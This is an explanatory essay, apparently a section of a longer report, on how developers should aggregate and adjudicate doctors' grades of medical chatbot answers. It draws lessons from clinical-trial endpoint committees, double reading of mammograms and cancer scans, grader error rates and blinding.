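Most developers reduce the verdicts on a case to a single label, assuming that disagreement is mainly error that an average or a majority vote will cancel out. Hisada and colleagues settled disagreements in a review led by the physicians on the team. In the larger part of the German dataset, two physicians marked each answer. When they left an answer undecided, a tenth member of the panel voted, which settled 92% of 2,770 such answers. There is a good case for reducing verdicts to one label, because some disagreement is error and a developer who wants to rank two models needs one standard for both.

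*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) argues that reducing experts' ratings to a single label can destroy the most useful information. Three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages on eight factors. Their agreement was low, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) between 0.087 and 0.295, and it was lowest on suicide and self-harm, where a consistent standard matters most. They differed systematically, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they explained their ratings by different approaches to care: one put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third stressed cultural background. The paper argues that an average of their scores represents none of these approaches and could train a model to behave incoherently.

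The low agreement is convincing, but the explanation for it is less certain. The study had only one psychiatrist for each approach, so the differences could reflect personal habits rather than schools of thought, and people can give coherent reasons afterwards for ratings they made on instinct. The large gaps between raters also contrast with the 2.4% in HealthBench, perhaps partly because a five-point scale gives a strict doctor more room to mark answers down than a choice between "met" and "not met". If one rater is consistently a point harsher, a developer can correct for that, as the MedHELM researchers in effect did.

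Researchers who study labelling outside medicine have argued for keeping labellers' disagreements in the data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) separates errors, such as carelessness or misread instructions, from variation that reflects real ambiguity or differing values. It cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared chatbot answers. Over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements came purely from error. That share could well be different for doctors applying medical criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas also favour keeping all the labels, so that a benchmark can distinguish a model that was wrong from one that agreed with a minority of physicians.

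Keeping every label does not remove the errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each label as a grader's own view of the right answer plus some error in expressing it, and stresses that the error remains even after allowing for different views. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes one way to separate errors from real differences of view, in which graders explain their labels and the explanations are checked for validity in a second round. It also discusses "acceptable variation", a range within which graders may differ without anyone being wrong.

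A made-up example shows how each approach would handle a borderline answer. Someone writes that their mother has felt dizzy on standing up since she started blood pressure tablets, and asks if she should stop taking them. The chatbot replies that this is common at first, and that she should keep taking the tablets, stand up slowly, and ring her doctor if it gets worse. Ten doctors check whether the answer explains when she needs urgent help. Six write "met" and four write "not met".

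If six of ten doctors pass an answer, a majority vote labels it "met", the same label it would get if all ten had passed it. A developer who hired only two of the ten at random would see them disagree 53% of the time, both pass the answer 33% of the time and both fail it 13% of the time. Keeping each doctor's label preserves the 60% pass rate, but only if there are enough doctors to measure it, since two doctors can produce only pass rates of 0%, 50% or 100%.

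Now suppose the developer asks the doctors for their reasons. One of the six who passed the answer wrongly thought that any advice to contact a doctor was enough. Correcting this misreading makes the vote five to five. Three of the five who now fail the answer had pictured a frail woman of 80 who might fall and break a hip, while those who passed it had pictured someone in her fifties. If the message had given her age as 55, the vote would have been eight to two in favour. If it had said that she was 82 and had already fallen, most of the ten might have failed the answer. Neither the majority label nor the 60% pass rate would show that the verdict depended on her age.

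The last two doctors want a warning about fainting whatever her age, and no further detail would change their minds. They accept less risk than their colleagues, which is a difference of values. A majority vote can overrule them, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken. Storing their verdicts takes little effort, and a developer can still calculate a majority from the full set of labels. If only the majority is kept, the individual labels can't be recovered. Someone still has to decide whether an answer that two doctors in ten would fail is good enough to give to the public.

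## How do clinical trials decide whether an event happened?

A clinical trial's result depends on a count of events, so disagreements about whether an event happened must be settled. Suppose a trial of a heart drug counts hospital admissions for heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs. A patient with a weak heart arrives breathless, with swollen legs and a chest infection. The site investigator, the doctor running the trial at that hospital, reports an admission for heart failure, but a colleague might blame the infection. Large trials collect such reports from hundreds of hospitals, and many have an endpoint committee decide which events count.

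### From a hospital's report to a verdict

The committee works from a charter, which defines each event and sets out the procedure. *Comparison of Investigator-Reported and Centrally Adjudicated Heart Failure Outcomes* (Carson, Teerlink and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical charter from EMPEROR-Reduced, a trial of the drug empagliflozin in 3,730 patients with heart failure. A hospital admission counted only if heart failure was the main reason for it and it lasted at least 12 hours. The file also had to contain evidence of treatment for heart failure and objective signs that the condition was new or worse, either two physical examination findings or one plus a laboratory result. Some committees also require a minimum amount of information before ruling, as in the protocol for a stent trial, *Assessment of Cutting-Balloon Angioplasty with Novel Bioabsorbable Polymer-Coated Everolimus-Eluting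 Stent* (2024).

Next, staff assemble a case file. The POINT trial tested adding clopidogrel to aspirin in 4,881 people who had just had a minor stroke or a near-stroke. Each file held a checklist, discharge summaries, consultation notes, reports of head scans, laboratory values and a short account by the site investigator (Farrant, Easton and colleagues, 2019, *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process on the Results*). The committee can rule only on cases that reach it, so some trials also search for events that nobody reported. In EMPEROR-Reduced, a computer search of the safety data found 701 more possible admissions for heart failure, and the committee confirmed 83 of them.

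Before sending out the file, staff check that it doesn't reveal which treatment the patient received, since a reviewer who believes in the new drug might explain away events among the people taking it. This doesn't always work. In a Danish trial of a faster way to rule out heart attacks, the committee is officially blinded, but its members can work out the patient's group from the medical record in most cases, according to the protocol, *A multicentre, randomized, controlled open-label trial to compare an Accelerated Rule-Out protocol*.

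Two reviewers then judge the file separately. In POINT, software picked them at random according to the type of event. If they disagreed, a third reviewer judged the case alone, and if the third disagreed with both, the committee's chair decided. In the seven heart failure trials that Wandel, Desai and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials*, committees instead discussed cases on which the reviewers disagreed, and the chair broke any ties. In EMPEROR-Reduced, rejecting an event was harder than confirming one, because two reviewers could close a non-fatal case only if both agreed with the site investigator. Every other case went to the full committee.

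Quality checks vary more than the other steps. The protocol for CHARITY, a trial in heart disease caused by Chagas infection, requires reviewers to practise on test cases before they start. POINT never sent finished cases back for a second verdict, so Farrant and colleagues could not measure how consistent each reviewer was.

The most thorough check was on TECOS, a trial of the diabetes drug sitagliptin. After feedback from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the manufacturer hired a second committee to judge every possible heart failure admission again, using the same definition and without seeing the first verdicts. The two committees agreed on 82.7% of 998 cases, as Scirica, Im and colleagues (2022) report in *Re‐adjudication of the Trial Evaluating Cardiovascular Outcomes with Sitagliptin (TECOS)*. The second committee rejected 102 of the 692 admissions that the first had accepted,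 and accepted 71 of the 306 that the first had rejected.

Those figures give a kappa of about 0.60, not far above the 0.51 and 0.54 for doctors who graded chatbot answers in the Japanese and Chinese projects. Agreement was probably lower because the committees worked more than five years apart and the second sometimes had extra documents. But even with a charter, full case files and experienced reviewers, the committees disagreed on about one case in six, and Scirica and colleagues say no method can determine which committee was right.

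### What committees changed

ADVANCE tested blood pressure drugs and intensive control of blood sugar in 11,140 people with type 2 diabetes. The main outcome combined heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths with kidney and eye disease. *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process on the Results* (Hata, Arima and colleagues, 2013) compared the trial's results with and without the adjudication committee's decisions. Site investigators reported at least one such event in 2,443 participants. The committee confirmed events for 2,077 of them, or 85%, and added 48 other participants.

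Adjudication raised the estimated risk reduction from 8% to 9% for the blood pressure drugs and from 8% to 10% for blood sugar control. Both changes were well within the margin of error. The committee discarded more events than it added, so most confidence intervals became slightly wider and the trial lost a little statistical power. Hata and colleagues think the process probably cost more than a million dollars.

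POINT had a similar result. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of events in the trial's two groups, was 0.76 by the site investigators' verdicts and 0.75 by the committee's. The investigators and the committee agreed on 90.7% of events in the main outcome but on only 58.3% of deaths from blocked blood vessels. The reporting form had no box for that kind of death, so the researchers reconstructed the investigators' verdicts afterwards from other answers. A developer could create similar false disagreement by giving two groups of doctors different forms.

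Reviews of many trials also find little difference, on average, between treatment effects based on site investigators' assessments and those based on a committee's. Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (2016) covers 47 trials with 275,078 patients. For each trial, the reviewers divided the treatment's odds ratio according to site investigators by its odds ratio according to the committee, so 1 means no difference. The average was 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.04). In *Outcome assessment by central adjudicators vs site investigators in stroke trials*, Godolphin, Bath and colleagues did a similar calculation for 15 stroke trials and got 1.02 (0.95 to 1.09).

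This evidence is a little weaker than it looks. In nine of the 15 stroke trials, either the committee knew the site investigator's diagnosis or the researchers didn't report whether it did. Reviewers who have seen a colleague's diagnosis may be inclined to accept it. Many of the treatments also had little or no effect. In *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* (2025), a stroke trial in nine European countries, local and central disability scores differed for 25.8% of patients, yet both sets of scores suggested that none of three treatments worked. We would expect that result even if the scoring were poor, because random errors don't, on average, make an ineffective treatment look effective.

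### Why random error leaves the conclusion intact

Suppose that a share *p* of patients truly have an event. Assessors wrongly record an event in a share *φ* of the patients who had none (the false-positive rate) and miss a share *θ* of the real events (the false-negative rate). The rate they observe is the real events they catch plus the false alarms:

observed rate = *p*(1 − *θ*) + (1 − *p*)*φ* = *φ* + *p*(1 − *φ* − *θ*)

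If the error rates are the same in both arms of the trial, the *φ* at the front cancels when one arm's rate is subtracted from the other's:

observed difference = true difference × (1 − *φ* − *θ*)

Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, use this formula to show how errors change a trial's result. If the true difference is 20 percentage points and both error rates are 5%, the trial will show 18 points on average. If both are 15%, it will show 14. If the true difference is zero, the trial will show zero on average. Errors that are equally common in both arms therefore shrink a real effect and may hide it, but they don't systematically create one. Blinding matters because it makes equal error rates between arms plausible.

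The same arithmetic works for chatbots. Suppose that 10% of chatbot A's answers and 5% of chatbot B's contain a severe error, and that the doctors who grade them have a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 20%:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate of severe errors | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| Severe errors that doctors catch | 8% | 4% | 4 |
| False alarms | 4.5% | 4.75% | −0.25 |
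| **Observed rate** | **12.5%** | **8.75%** | **3.75** |

The formula gives the same gap, 5 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.20) = 3.75. The doctors still rank the chatbots correctly, but the developer needs more answers to be sure of the ranking. An 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level would take about 1,060 answers from each chatbot with these labels, compared with about 430 with perfect labels.

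### When the errors differ between arms

Errors that favour one treatment are far more damaging than random ones. The review *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022) describes simulations of both kinds. In one blinded trial with 5,000 patients, assessors would have had to misclassify 64.9% of events at random before the trial missed a real effect. When the errors favoured one treatment, misclassifying between 2.1% and 6% of participants was enough to change the result.

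The Cochrane review has some evidence that this happens in practice. In the 35 trials whose site investigators didn't know who received which treatment, the average ratio was 1.00. In two trials where they did know, and where the committee identified events independently, it was 0.76, which suggests that the site investigators' reports were biased toward the new treatment. In ten others, the committee saw only events that unblinded investigators had picked out. The ratio there was 1.11, which shows no such bias, possibly because a committee can't restore events it never receives. The confidence intervals for both unblinded groups include 1, and the 0.76 comes from only two trials, so these results are a reason for caution but not a reliable estimate of the bias.

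Knowing the treatment doesn't always bias an assessor. *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee* (2021) examined a stroke trial whose assessor was not formally blinded and found few errors, which were similar in both arms. The ratio in the 15 stroke trials didn't depend on blinding either, perhaps because a stroke is fairly easy to recognise.

Committees also matter more when the event is hard to judge. Hata and colleagues cite PURSUIT, a trial whose patients already had acute heart trouble when they joined, which made new heart attacks difficult to diagnose. The committee's verdicts led to an importantly different estimate of the treatment's effect. In another trial, site investigators and reviewers judged how likely it was that the treatment had caused a serious adverse event. They agreed only 54% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.31. Judging whether a chatbot's answer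 could cause serious harm seems closer to this task than to deciding whether someone has had a stroke.

### Rejected events and strict definitions

Wandel and colleagues analysed seven trials with a total of 46,691 patients. Novartis sponsored all seven and employed several of the researchers. The trials' committees confirmed 87.9% to 99.2% of cardiovascular deaths, but only 61.6% to 88.0% of hospital admissions for heart failure. If the rejected admissions had been false alarms, one might expect those patients to have done better afterwards.

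In most of the trials, patients died at similar rates whether their reported hospital admission was confirmed or rejected. In PARADIGM-HF, one of the two largest of them to enrol people with heart failure, 36.7% of patients died after a confirmed first admission and 36.4% after a rejected one, compared with 14.2% of patients with no reported admission. The clearest exception was ASTRONAUT, where 30.0% died after a confirmed admission and 18.9% after a rejected one, but only 95 patients there had a rejected admission.

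This doesn't prove that the committees were wrong, because people with weak hearts are more likely to die after a hospital admission for any reason. A patient admitted with pneumonia might do just as badly as one admitted for heart failure. The reasons for rejection are better evidence, and they differed between trials. In EMPEROR-Reduced, the committee decided that 304 of the 324 admissions it rejected had another main cause. In PARAGON-HF, nearly 92% of rejections happened because nobody had recorded enough of the required signs, symptoms or treatment, so those patients may well have had heart failure.

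The EMPEROR-Reduced committee had the same problem at its first meeting. Members found cases they all considered heart failure but that didn't meet the charter's definition, largely because nobody had documented the physical findings. They persuaded the trial's leaders to also count patients who had symptoms and received specific treatment, which added 93 admissions. The hazard ratio was 0.75 with either the committee's verdicts or the site investigators'. But the count based on the site investigators' reports reached the target number of events three months sooner.

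In PARAGON-HF, the choice of verdicts affected whether the trial counted as a success. It compared sacubitril/valsartan with valsartan alone in 4,822 people whose hearts still pumped out a near-normal share of their blood with each beat. The FDA (2020) set out both results in a briefing document for its advisers:

| Verdicts | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 0.87 | 0.75 to 1.01 | 0.06 |
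| Site investigators | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.97 | 0.01 |

The FDA's staff called the two estimates of benefit "virtually identical". The site investigators' verdicts included about 400 more events, which narrowed the interval enough to bring the p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the trial's plan had specified that the committee's verdicts would count, and nobody looked at the result using the investigators' verdicts until the main analysis had narrowly failed. According to MDedge's *FDA panel supports expanded HF role for sacubitril/valsartan*, the panel's consumer representative asked whether approval would encourage other companies to search failed trials for a better answer. The panel still voted 12 to 1 that the data supported using the drug, as Novartis (2020) announced, and the FDA later widened the drug's label.

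The objection to searching for a more favorable result is sound and also applies to chatbots. A developer who tries several definitions of a severe error after seeing the labels can probably find one that makes the new model look safer. Developers should choose the main definition before seeing the labels and report any others alongside it.

PARAGON-HF also shows how a strict definition loses information. A reviewer may write the same "no" because the file shows that the patient had pneumonia or because nobody wrote down that the patient's legs were swollen. The FDA's staff argued that forcing every case into yes or no "wastes information" and suggested giving "partial credit" according to the strength of the evidence. The second TECOS committee similarly had a separate category, "suspected event", for cases in which the documents supported the diagnosis but did not meet the definition.

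A criterion might require a chatbot to tell someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. If the chatbot instead tells the person to get to an emergency department immediately, a doctor who follows the wording must write "not met", the same label that an answer recommending antacids would get. It would be better to ask the doctor both whether the answer meets the criterion as written and how dangerous they think it is.

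Strictness does have a statistical advantage when events are rare. A common shortcut in some trials is to show the committee only the events that a site investigator has reported, and to count an event only if both say it happened. Suppose a developer does this with the two chatbots, sending a second doctor only the answers that the first has flagged. If the doctors' mistakes are independent, the false-positive rate falls from 5% to 0.25% and the false-negative rate rises from 20% to 36%. The observed gap shrinks from 3.75 points to about 3.2, and Kahan and colleagues advise against the shortcut in most cases because of this kind of bias. But because there are so few false alarms, detecting the gap would take only about 730 answers per chatbot, down from 1,060. The doctors would miss more than a third of the severe errors, which may be tolerable for ranking two chatbots but not for finding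 out what one of them gets wrong.

### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

The trial evidence applies best when a developer wants to know whether a new version of a chatbot is better than the old one. If both versions answer the same questions and the doctors make the same kinds of mistake in grading each, moderate error will make a difference harder to detect without favouring either version. Sending every answer to a full committee would then probably be poor value. Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery report that adjudication in nine stroke trials cost an average of about £2,300 for each verdict it changed and did not alter the trials' conclusions.

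Equal error rates are harder to achieve when doctors grade chatbots. Trial staff can remove the drug's name from a case file because the reviewer needs to see only what happened to the patient. A doctor grading a chatbot has to read its answer. Hiding the chatbot's name helps, but its writing style may still affect how many errors the doctor notices. Suppose two chatbots both make severe errors in 10% of answers, but doctors miss 20% of the first one's errors and 40% of the second's because the second writes more fluently. If doctors also wrongly report a severe error in 5% of each chatbot's other answers, the first will appear to make severe errors in 12.5% of answers and the second in 10.5%. The grading creates the whole two-point gap, and collecting more answers would only make the developer more confident in it. Doctors in Zheng and colleagues' study agreed more often about some chatbots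 than others, which is a reason to doubt that error rates are equal.

The formula also assumes that every case has a correct verdict. That is reasonable for a heart attack, even if nobody can tell from the file whether one happened. When doctors differ only in how much risk they would accept, the assumption is less reasonable, because neither verdict is a false positive or a false negative.

The biggest difference is that a trial can often rely on the difference between its arms, in which false alarms largely cancel out, while someone deciding whether to release a chatbot also needs to know how often it makes severe errors. That rate includes all the false alarms. With the doctors in the example, a chatbot that never made a severe error would still appear to make one in 5% of its answers. If the developer had set a limit of 6%, chatbot B would fail because its observed rate is 8.75%, even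 though its true rate is 5%.

This problem also arises when researchers weigh a drug's benefits against its harms. In the 15 stroke trials, the committees' decisions made the odds that a patient was counted as having an event 9% lower. This did not change the comparison between treatments, but Godolphin and colleagues point out that it could change the balance between the strokes a drug prevents and the bleeding it causes.

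## What does blinded double reading add?

A developer can reduce false alarms and missed errors by having more than one doctor grade each answer. Breast screening programmes and cancer trials have long used double reading for X-rays and scans, usually with a third reader or a small group to settle disagreements.

### Two readers for every mammogram

In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for more tests. They may be radiologists, breast clinicians or specially trained radiographers, and each must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. CO-OPS, a trial of reader fatigue, recorded their decisions at 46 screening centres. When the two readers disagreed, 13 centres asked a third reader and 33 asked a group of two or more (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, 2021).

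*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) covers 805,206 of the women in CO-OPS. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of them, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. Arbitration cut the recall rate to 4.08%. The programme found 7,055 cancers, including 627 (8.9%) that only the second reader had spotted. Compared with following the first reader alone, double reading with arbitration sent about 5,400 fewer women for tests and found more cancers.

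The benefit is probably smaller than those figures suggest. The cancers that only the second reader spotted tended to be smaller and less aggressive, and some might never have caused harm. The first reader might also have read the mammogram more carefully if they had known that nobody else would check it.

The rule for settling disagreements matters as much as the second reader. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 screenings in a Dutch region where a woman was recalled if either reader wanted it, with no arbitration. Adding the second reader raised the number of cancers found from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screenings and the recall rate from 3.0% to 3.6%. The first reader caused 3.8 false alarms for every cancer found, and the second caused 6.5 for every extra one. A developer who labels an answer dangerous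 whenever either of two doctors says so should similarly expect to catch more dangerous answers but mislabel more safe ones.

Arbitration avoids many of those false alarms, but it also overrules some readers who were right. In Norway, two radiologists each score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5, and a score of 2 or more from either one sends the case to a consensus discussion. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women. For 23% of the cancers that screening found, only one of the two radiologists had flagged the case. After consensus discussions, radiologists dismissed 30,242 women without further tests. Over the next two years, 3.9 per 1,000 of these women were diagnosed with breast cancer between screenings, compared with 1.7 per 1,000 of those whom both radiologists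 had passed. An overruled flag still indicated a higher risk of cancer, which is another reason for a developer to keep the original labels after arbitration.

### Central readers in cancer trials

Cancer trials use double reading to decide whether a patient's tumours have grown. The hospital's own doctors read the scans, and the sponsor often sends the same scans to a central group. In 2004, the FDA recommended two readers for this central review, according to *Can we predict discordant RECIST 1.1 evaluations in double read clinical trials?* The central readers don't know which treatment the patient received.

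*Setting the standard* (Goldmacher, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual "2 + 1" arrangement. Each trial has a pool of about four to ten radiologists, any of whom can be one of the two main readers or the arbiter on a given case. The trial's charter lists the disagreements that bring in the arbiter, such as different dates for when the cancer progressed. The organisers also slip old cases back into a reader's queue after a break to check whether the reader gives the same verdict. They track how often each reader's cases go to arbitration and how often the arbiter sides with that reader, and they retrain readers when the figures look wrong. HealthBench has no equivalent of these repeated cases.

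Even so, central readers often disagree. Beaumont, Cantini and colleagues (2026), in *What are RECIST 1.1 progressions made of?*, analysed five lung cancer trials whose 17 readers each had at least ten years' experience. The definition of progression is fairly precise, requiring that the combined diameter of selected tumours grow by more than 20% and at least 5 mm, that other tumours grow unmistakably, or that a new tumour appear. For 39.3% of the 1,718 patients, the readers disagreed about whether or when the cancer had progressed.

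In about half of those disagreements, both readers saw progression but one reported it later, usually by one treatment cycle. That leaves roughly 20% of patients for whom the readers disagreed about whether the cancer had progressed at all.

The choice of what counts as a disagreement can therefore double the apparent rate. It also determines how many cases need an arbiter. The choice is obvious when a chatbot's answer is labeled "met" or "not met", but on a scale of harm from none to severe, the developer has to decide beforehand whether a split between "mild" and "moderate" is worth a third doctor's time.

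### How many graders are enough?

A majority vote of three graders produces a false alarm only if at least two of them make the same mistake. Suppose each doctor wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers, and one doctor's mistakes are unrelated to another's. Kahan and colleagues work out the false-positive rate for the majority as follows:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The first term is the chance that exactly two of the three are wrong, and the second is the chance that all three are. Three doctors thus cut the rate from 10% to 2.8%. If they always make the same mistakes, it stays at 10%. To study cases in between, Kahan and colleagues use a statistical model, the beta-binomial, in which some cases are more likely than others to mislead everyone. For a 10% false-positive rate it gives these results:

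| Correlation between graders' mistakes | One grader | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 8.8% | 8.4% |

Kahan and colleagues simulated trials in which both error rates were 20%. Going from one assessor to three raised the chance of detecting a real treatment effect from 40.1% to 55.9% when the correlation between assessors was 0.1, but only from 39.6% to 39.7% when it was 0.9. Going from five assessors to seven added only 3.7 percentage points, even at the low correlation. The researchers conclude that more than three assessors will rarely be worth the cost, because published correlations between assessors are often above 0.5.

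That last step is probably too pessimistic. The published figures measure how often assessors' verdicts match after correcting for chance, and verdicts match partly because assessors are right. Suppose half of a set of answers are dangerous and two doctors each mislabel 10% at random. They will agree on 82% of the answers, which gives a kappa of 0.64, even though their mistakes are unrelated. Adding a third such doctor and taking the majority verdict would still cut the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. So a developer can't tell from kappa alone how much another grader would help. To find out, the developer would need to compare the doctors' verdicts with a better standard, such as a later diagnosis, and see whether they misjudge the same answers.

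Three doctors per case is still a sensible default, because the gains from adding more shrink quickly even when their mistakes are unrelated. If the first two agree, a third cannot change the majority, so the developer needs the third only when they split. At HealthBench's split rate of 22.5%, that means an average of about 2.2 verdicts per case instead of three. The labels stay the same only if the third doctor gives the verdict they would have given as one of the original two.

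### Mistakes that both graders make

Arbitration can't catch a visible cancer that both radiologists overlook, because no third reader sees the mammogram. In Norway, 911 women developed a cancer between screenings, and both radiologists had passed 735 of them. Many of those cancers were probably too small to see or hadn't yet formed, since Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which only 20% to 25% of such cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram.

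The same thing can happen when a doctor and a model judge grade a chatbot. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain a severe error, each grader catches 75 of the 100, and neither raises false alarms. An expert reviews every disagreement and always gets it right. The table compares two graders whose mistakes are unrelated with two who tend to miss the same errors:

| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared mistakes |
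|---|---|---|
| Both catch the error | 56 | 70 |
| Only the doctor catches it | 19 | 5 |
| Only the model judge catches it | 19 | 5 |
| Neither catches it | 6 | 20 |
| **Severe errors in the final labels** | **94** | **80** |
| **Share of these the doctor caught** | **80%** | **94%** |

The doctor actually catches 75% of the errors in both columns. But when the mistakes are shared, the doctor and the model judge both appear to catch 94% when scored against the final labels. The chatbot also looks safer, with 80 severe errors instead of 100. There are fewer disagreements too, which a developer could easily take as a sign of good labelling.

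In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested a Google algorithm on 25,326 retinal photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. When the algorithm and the local grader disagreed, and at least one of them had found disease serious enough to refer, retinal specialists reviewed the photograph. When the two agreed, their shared grade became the reference standard without review, except for a random 5% that the specialists checked.

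The specialists confirmed about 96% of the shared grades in that sample. But most photographs had shared grades, so the other 4% represented many photographs, including many cases of disease that both had missed. When the researchers extended the sample's results to all the unreviewed photographs, the algorithm's sensitivity (the share of referable disease it detected) fell from 96.8% to 86.2%, and the local graders' fell from 73.4% to 61.1%. The algorithm still clearly beat the graders, but anyone who relied on the original figure would have expected it to miss about 3% of referable cases instead of 14%. The paper also reports corrected figures for swelling at the centre of the retina, but these are harder to trust because the paper gives the specialists' agreement with the shared grades as 87.5% in one place and 99.1% in another.

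Some studies use a weaker version of this design. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined 167 datasets used to test the accuracy of AI systems for eye images. A single grader had labelled 29 of them, and in some of these studies an expert reviewed only the cases where the grader and the AI disagreed. Such a review can only improve the AI's score, because each disagreement counts as an AI error until the expert reviews it, and the expert never sees the cases that the AI and the grader both got wrong.

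Another way to save money is to send experts only the cases that a first grader has flagged, which, as the trial evidence showed, makes missed events more common. Kahan and colleagues point out that the logic is contradictory, since it trusts the first grader to say that nothing happened but not to say that something did. They also work out when the shortcut is at least as good as having the expert judge everything. If *φ* is a false-positive rate and *θ* a false-negative rate, with 1 for the first grader and 2 for the expert, the condition is:

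*φ*₂(1 − *φ*₁) ≥ *θ*₁(1 − *θ*₂)

Suppose both graders wrongly flag 5% of safe answers and the expert misses 20% of dangerous ones. The shortcut is worthwhile only if the first grader misses less than about 6% of dangerous answers, and a grader that good would have little need for the expert. Kahan and colleagues suggest letting the first grader clear only the cases that are definitely not events and pass on the rest. That would work for chatbots if doctors can reliably recognise a safe answer, but the shared misses in Norway and Thailand are a reason for some caution.

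A random check of agreed cases, like the one in Thailand, is a better safeguard. The number of cases checked matters more than the percentage. The Thai sample contained 1,250 photographs. In the right-hand column of the table, the two graders agree that 920 answers are safe, but 20 of those contain a severe error. A 5% sample of the 920 would be 46 answers, with one severe error on average, and could easily contain none. A developer with 1,000 answers would need to check several hundred of the agreed ones to get even a rough estimate of how many severe errors both graders missed.

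### Hiding the other grader's verdict

English screening centres can choose whether to hide the first reader's opinion from the second reader. If they do, the software shows "Entered" in place of the opinion. Most centres in CO-OPS didn't hide it, and the second reader was blinded for only 34.2% of the 1,119,191 women whom Cooper and colleagues studied.

Seeing the first reader's recall made the second reader more likely to agree with it. Among women attending for the first time, the second reader repeated a recall an estimated 74.7% of the time when it was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. If the first reader had passed the mammogram, the second recalled about 2.3% of women whether or not that decision was visible. So second readers seem to have copied some recalls, but not decisions to pass a mammogram. At most centres, a copied recall would skip arbitration because it looks like agreement,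 and the woman would go straight for tests that an arbiter might have spared her.

After arbitration, centres recalled 3.96% of women when the second reader was blinded and 4.16% when not. Of the recalled women, 22.1% had cancer with blinding and 20.6% without, and the number of cancers found did not clearly differ. But blinding was not assigned at random. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, and they can't have been influenced by the second reader's verdict because they read first. Some of the difference therefore probably comes from the centres themselves, although results were similar at six centres that used both methods.

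Blinding had a different effect in the Dutch programme, where either reader could trigger a recall. A study that Cooper and colleagues cite found that the programme detected 75.5% of cancers without blinding and 83.1% with it, while the recall rate rose from 2.9% to 3.3%. Hiding the first reader's verdict keeps the second opinion independent, and the rule for resolving disagreements determines whether that opinion mostly prevents false alarms or mostly catches more disease.

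When the first reader recalled a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if blinded to that decision and 33.0% if not. The difference is modest, and unblinded readers clearly did not just copy the first reader. But a chatbot developer can hide the first grader's label from the second with almost no effort, and doing so makes the agreement figures more meaningful, because visible labels make graders look more reliable than they are.

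### Hiding where an answer came from

Grading an answer without knowing its source is like assessing a patient in a drug trial without knowing which treatment they received. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) collected 21 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect on the odds by 36%. Most of the outcomes were subjective, as are judgments of a chatbot's advice.

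Goldmacher and colleagues appear to have found the opposite in 39 cancer trials, all run by the drug company Merck, which also employed most of the researchers. Hospital doctors and central readers disagreed about whether the cancer had progressed in 17.8% of patients when the doctors knew the treatment, and in 17.6% when they didn't. These rates combine the patients who received the new drug with those who didn't. If doctors were slow to report progression on the new drug and quick to report it on the old one, the overall rate of disagreement might barely change, yet the drug would look better than it was. A developer checking whether graders favour one chatbot over another therefore has to compare the graders' errors on each one's answers.

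People also judge medical advice differently when they think an AI wrote it. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people identical advice under different labels. People rated it less reliable and less empathetic when it was labelled as coming from an AI, or from a doctor using AI, than when it was labelled as coming from a doctor alone. The participants were members of the public, so the result doesn't show how large the effect would be among doctors who check an answer against written criteria. A doctor paid by the developer might instead rate AI answers more favourably.

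Removing the chatbot's name from an answer may not hide its source. Chatbots differ in length, layout and tone, and a doctor who has graded a few dozen answers may recognise each one's style. A developer can test this by asking people to guess which chatbot wrote each answer and explain what gave it away. It would be better to ask people who aren't grading, because a grader who expects the newer version to be better may guess correctly from the quality of the advice. Asking graders before they grade would also draw their attention to the source.

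If style reveals the source, the developer could remove headings and bullet points or ask every chatbot for answers of the same length. But layout and length affect safety. A warning in the first line protects people better than the same warning in the ninth paragraph, and patients will see the unedited answer. So the developer should probably base the main safety labels on unedited answers and use edited ones only to check for bias.

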